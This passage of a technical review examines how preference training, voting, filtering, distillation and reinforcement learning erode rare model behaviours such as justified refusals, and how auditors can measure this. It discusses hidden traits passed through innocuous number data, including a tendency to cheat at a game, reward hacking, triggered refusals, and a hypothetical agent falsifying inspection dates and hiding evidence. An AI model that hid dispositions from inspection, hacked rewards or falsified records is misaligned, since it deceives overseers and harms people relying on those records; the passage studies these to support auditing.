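For minority dispositions, the rare answers matter more than the average. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 metaphors from 43 of the original models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the responses, but the rest of the pool contained well over a hundred other comparisons. In a newer set of 750 responses from 15 models, most of the rare comparisons came from five models that tended to list several metaphors. Among responses that gave a single metaphor, the variety was equivalent to fewer than two equally common ideas. A model can therefore still list a rare answer after it has almost stopped choosing it as its only one.

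### Raters who prefer the familiar

People who rate answers may be one reason for the narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text typicality bias. They model a rater's score for a response y as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π₀(y) + noise

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives it, and α is the strength of the bias. Training to maximise this score, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, leads to

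π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The bias term inside the exponential turns into another power of π₀, which gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several responses are equally useful, the last factor cancels and only the power γ remains. Any positive bias raises γ above 1, which makes common responses more likely and rare ones less likely.

Suppose γ is 2, and the base model refuses a doubtful instruction with one standard sentence 10% of the time and otherwise complies in one standard way. If raters find the two equally useful, training cuts the refusal rate to 1.2%, close to the 0.86% that a five-sample majority vote would leave. The refusal rate after training is lower when refusals vary in wording, as it is after a vote. The 60% refusal rate in the earlier example, split among four wordings, falls to 36%. Raters who thought refusing was more useful could reverse either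 result.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both responses in each pair had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Matching on correctness doesn't control for other kinds of quality, though. Predictable text may be clearer, in which case part of α reflects a good reason to prefer it.

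The evidence that typicality bias exists is stronger than the evidence that it is the main cause of mode collapse. In Zhang and colleagues' own measurements of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the variety of its poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after imitation training and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training. Springer and colleagues' explanation, narrow training data, fits that part of the loss better.

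*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) offers another explanation for the loss at the preference stage, one that doesn't depend on raters preferring typical text. When raters disagree, the usual penalty term makes the model favour the majority's choice far more often than the raters do. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers that start out equally likely, and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the trained model should choose that answer 98% of the time under the standard formula.

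### How far a prompt restores variety

Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. On creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. After Tulu 3's preference training, poems requested this way kept about two thirds of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for an ordinary request, so much of the variety that seemed lost was still in the model.

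*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for a choice among equally likely options, instruction-tuned models returned the same option in more than 94% of calls, even though they could describe the correct distribution.

Asking a model for several answers may increase variety more than asking it for probabilities does. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list of five and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For poems, however, the probabilities accounted for most of the gain. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, rewording a request made the most common metaphor less dominant but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

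These results count against Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes made when a model is used cannot fix the loss on their own. Their evidence was that switching off Think's reasoning step restored no variety, which is little evidence about whether other prompts would.

The choice of prompt also affects models trained on the outputs. Zhang and colleagues had models invent 1,000 maths questions and trained smaller models on them. Training on questions from ordinary prompts lowered the smaller models' average accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%, while training on questions from the best version of their prompting method raised it to 37.5%.

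### Refusals filtered out of training data

Some developers report deleting refusals from model-written training data. *CAT-Translate* (2026), a report on small Japanese–English translation models, says that OpenAI's gpt-oss models sometimes refused to translate text, often from medical abstracts. A filter for unusually short outputs removed most of these refusals, and a search for repeated words such as "sorry" and "refuse" caught others. Most people would call refusing to translate a medical abstract a mistake, so the filtering probably did more good than harm, but a keyword search can't tell whether a refusal is justified.

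Filtering can also change how much each model contributes to a shared pool. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a dataset for training hate-speech detectors, built by asking several models to write hateful text. After the researchers removed refusals and other invalid outputs, Claude 3 Haiku had usable text for 12.3% of the prompts (about 19,000 samples) and GPT-4o mini for 70.5% (about 110,000). Removing refusals makes sense for a detector, which needs examples of hate speech. But a chat model trained on a pool filtered this way would have no examples of refusal to learn from, and most of its training data would come from the models that refused least.

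Quality filters may have a similar effect even if their criteria don't mention refusals. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping only reasoning samples that got the maximum score on all five scales, and removing questions about the model itself. Whether a well-argued refusal can pass such a filter depends on what earns a high score. Jiang and colleagues found that automated judges match human ratings less well on answers that people disagree about, so such filters may be least reliable for unusual but defensible responses.

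Filtering by agreement appears in published pipelines too. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) has a model write a problem with a target answer, then solve it several times, and drops the problem if the majority answer differs from the target. This removes badly posed problems along with any that most attempts get wrong. Agreement can be a very good filter. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), a model that judges answers about images improved more from pairs chosen by majority vote than from pairs chosen with the answer key, by 8.6% and 9.5% on two tests, partly because the vote let more examples through.

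### What distilled models inherit

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher, which is usually larger. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested whether a rare kind of refusal survives distillation. The teachers had learned to refuse almost every time a hidden trigger appeared. Students that trained on the teachers' sampled text inherited little of this behaviour, though they did inherit broad traits. Students that trained on the teachers' probabilities for each next token could inherit substantially more of the refusal behaviour.

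This is consistent with the effect of sampling on rare behaviours, since a sample may contain no examples of a response that the model could still give. However, a refusal tied to an arbitrary trigger is a poor proxy for a principled one, because a refusal based on a general reason would appear in more of the training text and might therefore survive better.

Student models can learn from a teacher without copying its refusal rate. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports that a teacher model altered to refuse requests rejected nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students learned safer behaviour without the excessive refusals, so in this case losing the teacher's habit was an improvement.

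Distillation can also weaken refusals that a student already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that students became more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests after distillation on harmless tasks, and that prompt templates made the harmful compliance worse. Forgetting could explain the result even if the teacher's answers had no flaws.

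Checking a teacher model's answers for correctness doesn't remove its influence on the student. In *Imprinting* (2026), students trained on correct answers to reasoning and knowledge questions later shifted towards either safety or pragmatism in their decisions, depending on the teacher. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distilled models focus on whether they keep the teacher's skills and don't assess whether traits such as refusal also transfer. A developer who relied on those evaluations could miss that a model had stopped refusing some requests or started refusing others.

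## Tests of recovery and prevention

When a successor model no longer refuses to falsify inspection dates, the developer has to find out, before choosing a repair, whether training erased the tendency to refuse or only suppressed it.

The easiest test is to change the prompt. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in ordinary software projects and asked AI agents to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B refused 7.3% of the time, but 69.0% of the time when instructed to assess each project's safety and refuse unsafe ones. This shows that a model that rarely refuses in ordinary use can refuse much more often under a different prompt. It isn't a recovery, because nobody had trained this behaviour out of the model. A test of recovery would also need harmless projects, to check that the model isn't refusing everything.

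The results of light training are harder to interpret, since enough examples can teach a model a refusal it never had. A developer could give the same few examples to a control model that had never refused such requests. If the successor needs fewer examples than the control to start refusing, or applies the refusal to more kinds of records, some of the old disposition probably survived.

### Rare solutions after reinforcement learning

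A third test is to sample many more responses. Researchers have done this for mathematics and programming, where they compare a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. They measure pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

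1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training lowers the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 23%, although the accuracy of single answers drops by less than one percentage point.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more accurate on a single try, but that the base model solves more problems when both get many tries. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, notes that Yue and colleagues found this across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task. Some rare correct answers became harder to find even though the training involved no vote and the reward always favoured correct answers.

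Zhou attributes the loss of rare solutions to small samples. Training typically draws about eight responses per problem. A solution that the model produces 1% of the time is missing from 92% of such groups, and one that it produces 10% of the time is missing from 43%. Like a unanimous vote, a group in which every response is wrong provides no training signal. Updates from other problems still change the shared parameters, making the model's usual approaches more likely. The rare solution can therefore fade before training reinforces it, even though an exact calculation over all possible responses would have made it more common.

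The same thing could happen to a refusal found in 1% of responses, even if the developer had a perfect way to recognise justified refusals.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a different explanation, that training shifts probability among strategies the model uses on many problems. It proves that once different strategies work on different problems, any update that raises average single-answer accuracy must lower success on some problem. Suppose one strategy solves two problems and another solves a third. A model that uses the first strategy 60% of the time and the second 40% has an average single-answer accuracy of 53%, and with eight tries per problem it solves 99% of problems on average. If training shifts the split to 90% and 10%, single-answer accuracy rises to 63%, but success within eight tries falls to 86%.

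Other researchers dispute how general the limit is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned sequence of training problems can teach a model to solve problems that the base model could not. This claim is mainly about gaining new solutions, and the paper agrees that standard training can make some of the base model's rare solutions disappear.

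Zhou's remedy is to train differently on problems where the correct answer is rare. For each problem, the method samples eight answers from the original model. If at least one is correct, training proceeds as usual. If none is, training on that problem only penalises the model for moving away from the original. Across three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this beat ordinary training on single-answer accuracy and on the share of problems solved within many tries. The method requires eight extra samples per problem, which Zhou redraws every 100 steps. It also has to start early, because the penalty acts on the current model's own responses and can't restore a solution that the model has stopped producing.

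Even hundreds of failed samples don't prove that a model can no longer produce a solution. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) collected 1,833 programming problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had solved at most twice in 64 tries. With four ordinary samples per problem, the model solved 42 of the problems. When it laid out a tree of possible approaches and then followed four different ones, it solved 155. They estimate that ordinary sampling would have needed about 26 tries per problem to match that. An auditor who repeats one prompt could therefore conclude that a behaviour has been erased when it has only been suppressed.

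### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor can also acquire a disposition from data that contains no example of it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of the experiment as follows:

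1. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal or public figure.
2. The teacher continued sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removed anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A student that started from the same model as the teacher trained on 10,000 of these sequences.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal or public figure, and compared it with a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

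In the most extreme case, the name Donald Trump appeared in about 78% of a Qwen student model's responses, compared with 0.06% of the control's. Reading the data would not have revealed the cause. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the numbers produced by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes this to a direction in the model's internal activity. Pushing the teacher's activity in that direction produces the trait and slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same internal structure can match those numbers by shifting in the same direction, which gives it the trait too. In a different model, the same trait changes the numbers differently, so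 the match is much weaker.

Deleting the transcripts that show a behaviour may therefore fail to remove the disposition behind it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested this with a hidden tendency to cheat at a game. Students trained only on the cheating teacher's numbers tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with at most 7.3% for students trained on control numbers.

In principle, the same mechanism could preserve a refusal. If ten runs of one model produce nine compliant transcripts and one refusal, the nine still come from a model that refuses a tenth of the time. Training a copy of that model on only the nine compliant transcripts might weaken its tendency to refuse less than the missing example suggests. This is speculative, because nobody has shown that a principled refusal can be passed on through unrelated data. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* found that student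 models inherited little of their teachers' triggered refusals from sampled text.

The only relevant observation on refusals suggests that training can weaken a disposition to refuse. Before the experiment, Qwen declined to name a favourite politician in roughly 20–25% of responses, and so did the control student. After Qwen was trained on numbers from teachers that loved a politician, it declined less often, even though the training data contained no politics or refusals. The simplest explanation is that the new preference replaced the old reluctance, since a model can't both name a favourite and decline to.

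Subliminal learning is also fragile. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral-8B, and for a few animals, the students' preference fell when it was expected to rise. Africa and Mani tried to include the effect in their study of consistency training but dropped it because they couldn't induce it reliably across models and datasets.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give a likely reason for the mixed results. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation. A student trained to favor wolves named them in 50.4% of responses under the prompt used in training, but in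 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model named wolves 8.9% of the time.

The positive results don't show how widely this criticism applies, because Van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, as did *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which found the effect in every task it tested with one Qwen model. If a developer trains all of a model's parameters, hidden traits are probably less of a risk, but a filtered refusal is also less likely to survive.

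*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method that prevented such transfer without harming performance on the intended task. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reduced it while preserving much of what the student was meant to learn. Any such method would block a hidden refusal as readily as a hidden tendency to cheat. In the second paper, neutral number data also shifted some preferences, so a test for hidden traits needs a control student trained on ordinary output.

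### Training on the full spread of answers

Neither filtering nor luck will reliably keep the right dispositions, so developers need to protect them deliberately. They can keep original data in the training set, divide the data among several models, ask for several answers at once as in Verbalized Sampling, or protect contested answers during voting as in TTRL-Guard. A more direct remedy is to avoid using majority labels.

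Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, tested this on predicting the next word of a passage. They used a collection in which about 40 people had guessed each next word. Training on the majority label minimises −log q(w\*), where w\* is the most popular word and q is the model's probability for it. To use every guess, they instead minimised

−Σ p(w) · log q(w)

where p(w) is the share of people who chose the word w. This loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the people's.

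They then measured how far each model's guesses were from people's, on a scale from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no overlap).

| Training | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| Majority word only | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All the words people chose | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| One half of the people compared with the other | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Most of the improvement came from training on the majority word. Training on all the words roughly halved Mistral's remaining gap to the level of agreement between two groups of people, but it made little difference for the much smaller GPT-2.

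The method needs several answers to every prompt, though about 16 were enough for GPT-2. It may also reduce accuracy. On 55 factual questions with one right answer, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.0% to 12.7%. Most of this drop has little to do with keeping varied answers, because training on the passages' original words, with one answer each, had already cut accuracy to 22.9%. Groot and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

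The tests did not include refusals. Even if the method worked as well for refusals, preserving a correct minority response at its old rate would leave most of the problem unsolved. If a model refused to falsify records 10% of the time, its successor would still falsify them 90% of the time.

### Overturning the vote

Another approach is to keep the vote but overrule it when the minority seems to be right. *Minority Sentinel* describes a small statistical classifier that does this for debates among three models from different companies. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter held its position throughout, who introduced new arguments and how much each side endorsed the other. Some features are GPT-4o's scores for the reasoning. The classifier estimates the chance that the dissenter is right and overturns the vote if that chance is high enough.

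The table compares three rules on the 686 debates, out of 1,754, that ended in a split.

| Rule for split votes | Right changes | Wrong changes | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| Let GPT-4o decide | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Use the classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The classifier gains accuracy by rarely overruling the majority, and it leaves more than three quarters of the correct dissenters outvoted. Even its small gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each question set using the same predictions on which they then scored the method. With one threshold for all the sets, the gain was 1.1 points.

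The method worked best on grade-school mathematics, where all 11 of its changes were right. On common-sense questions, three changes were right and two were wrong. Disputes about doubtful instructions are probably more like the common-sense questions, because both sides can often give a plausible argument.

The classifier also needs past disagreements with known right answers, which a developer seldom has for refusals. *Minority Sentinel* doesn't test refusals or train a model on the corrected votes. In six of the nine votes that the classifier wrongly changed, the mistaken dissenter had behaved much like a correct one, for example by standing firm and offering what looked like independent arguments. An agent that argued persistently for a clever cheat might get a vote changed in the same way.

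People could review every split instead. In these debates, reviewers who made no mistakes would have raised accuracy by 10 points, but they would have had to check all 686 splits. A developer with few reviewers might reserve them for the kinds of instruction where a wrong majority does the most harm.

### Sampling for different approaches

Training can also make rare responses more common before any selection. Gurung and colleagues collected different approaches to each problem, then trained the model on the resulting solutions. They tried a tree of approaches and a plain list with estimated probabilities. The table shows the share of hard problems solved, averaged over two sets of programming problems that the model had not trained on.

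| Training data | Solved in one try | Solved within 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 ordinary samples per problem, correct ones kept | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 64 ordinary samples at high temperature, correct ones kept | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| 4 listed approaches per problem, correct ones kept | 1.8% | 17.5% |
| 4 listed approaches per problem, incorrect ones kept | 1.1% | 14.8% |

The method requires one extra call to the model per problem. Four solutions based on different approaches helped far more than 64 ordinary ones, so asking for different solutions works better than collecting more samples. Later training can reverse some of the benefit. After reinforcement learning, the 64-try figure fell from 17.5% to 16.0% for the model trained on listed approaches, although it rose from 15.5% to 18.0% for the tree version.

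The last row of the table is the most surprising, because wrong programs made better training data than correct ones chosen in the usual way. Gurung and colleagues take this as evidence that variety can matter more than correctness. For a developer worried about misconduct, the result also means that a model can learn from an approach whether or not it was good.

The experiments covered only programming and story planning. Applied to the inspection dates, the method might produce transcripts in which the agent refuses, asks who authorised the change, or makes only the changes that the inspector's log supports. It might also produce one in which the agent falsifies the dates and hides the evidence. Someone would still have to choose which transcripts to train on.

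### Adding safety examples

Of the remedies covered here that change a model's training data, only adding safety examples has been tested on harmful requests. After self-training on coding tasks had made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model less safe, Shao and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe responses. The share of harmful requests it handled safely rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the 64.0% it scored before self-training. The gain was 13 responses out of 400, which could be due to chance.

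The repair needed extra computing time and outside examples labelled by people. Shao and colleagues also point out that it makes the system less autonomous, which matters to developers who chose self-training to avoid relying on people. Even many general safety examples, such as ones about weapons or abuse, may not help with a refusal that depends on particular circumstances, such as inspection dates.

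They also tried to repair the three-answer coding workflow without training, by telling the step that combines the answers to avoid unsafe ones. Refusals of requests for malicious code rose from 5.6% to 13.1%, still far below the rate for a single answer. Developers can add such an instruction only once they know which step causes the problem.

The effect of the training also depends on which model supplies the examples. Africa and Mani replaced up to half of the pseudo-labels for a reward-hacking Llama model with answers from another model. Answers from the same Llama model before it had learned to cheat reduced the cheating further, while answers from a much larger Llama model made the training less effective. An earlier version of a model may therefore be a better source of corrective examples than a more capable model, though this comparison covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

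Safety examples differ from the other remedies because people choose which behaviour to strengthen. Methods that protect dissent indiscriminately also protect rare misconduct. For instance, training on the full range of transcripts from Vaid's coding agents would preserve the occasional cheating by agents that worked alone, while a majority vote should make it much rarer. The vote is the better tool for behaviour that is nearly always wrong when it is rare.

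### How many trials an audit needs

A developer who wants to know whether training has removed a refusal has to measure it before and after. Suppose the successor receives 300 doubtful instructions and refuses none of them. If its true refusal rate were p, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true refusal rate were about 1%, the audit would have a 5% chance of finding no refusals. Finding none therefore rules out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. It doesn't show that the rate is zero, since the audit would probably miss a refusal that occurs in one response out of 500. When no refusals are found, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the rate.

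The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every refusal. If an AI judge misses half of them, 300 trials with no recorded refusals can rule out only refusal rates above about 2%. If the judge mistakes 1% of compliant responses for refusals, it will report about three refusals in 300 trials from a model that never refuses. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

Detecting a partial decline takes more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from rate p₁ to rate p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, an auditor needs roughly

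n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials for each model. The factor 7.84 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm risk.

| Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Trials per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | about 100 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |

An audit with 100 trials per model would detect that a model had almost stopped refusing, but would usually miss a drop by half in its refusal rate. When refusals are rare, detecting even a drop by half takes many trials, so it may be better to look for prompts that the original model refused more often.

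The trials also need to cover enough different prompts. Sampling one request 430 times gives a precise measure of how a model handles that request but shows almost nothing about how it handles others. If the auditor draws 10 responses to each of 43 prompts and the model tends to treat each prompt consistently, the 430 responses may provide little more information about how it handles doubtful instructions in general than one response to each of a hundred different prompts would. Giving both models the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because differences between prompts then affect both models equally.

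### Testing by prompt type and by agent

A model's average refusal rate over many prompts can stay about the same while the model loses the refusals that matter. Suppose an audit covers ten types of instruction in equal numbers. Before training, the model refuses to falsify records 55% of the time and refuses each of the other nine types 5% of the time, for an average of 10%. After training, it never refuses to falsify records and refuses each of the others 11% of the time, so the average is still about 10%. With 43 trials per type, the auditor would see about 24 refusals to falsify records before training and none afterwards.

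Detecting smaller changes within one type takes the full 430 trials for that type, or 4,300 per model for all ten. Testing ten types separately also creates a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing has changed. Lowering the false-alarm risk for each type to 0.5% corrects for this, but raises the requirement to about 730 trials per type.

Auditors need to test each agent separately, because a population can lose its only reliable objector without any change in its average refusal rate. Thirty trials per agent are enough to distinguish an agent that always refuses from one that refuses 10% of the time, provided the auditor records which agent gave each response.

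Each doubtful instruction should also have a harmless counterpart. An agent that refuses to falsify an inspection date should still agree to correct a typing error in the same record. The gap between the two refusal rates measures how well the model still distinguishes the cases. If both rates rise together, training has made the model more reluctant in general.

Africa and Mani recommend repeating safety tests after consistency training, particularly when a developer moves to a larger model, because the direction of the effect can change with size. An audit is much more useful if the developer has kept the original model. Without that model, nobody can measure the rate before training, and the developer loses the most convenient source of examples for a repair.
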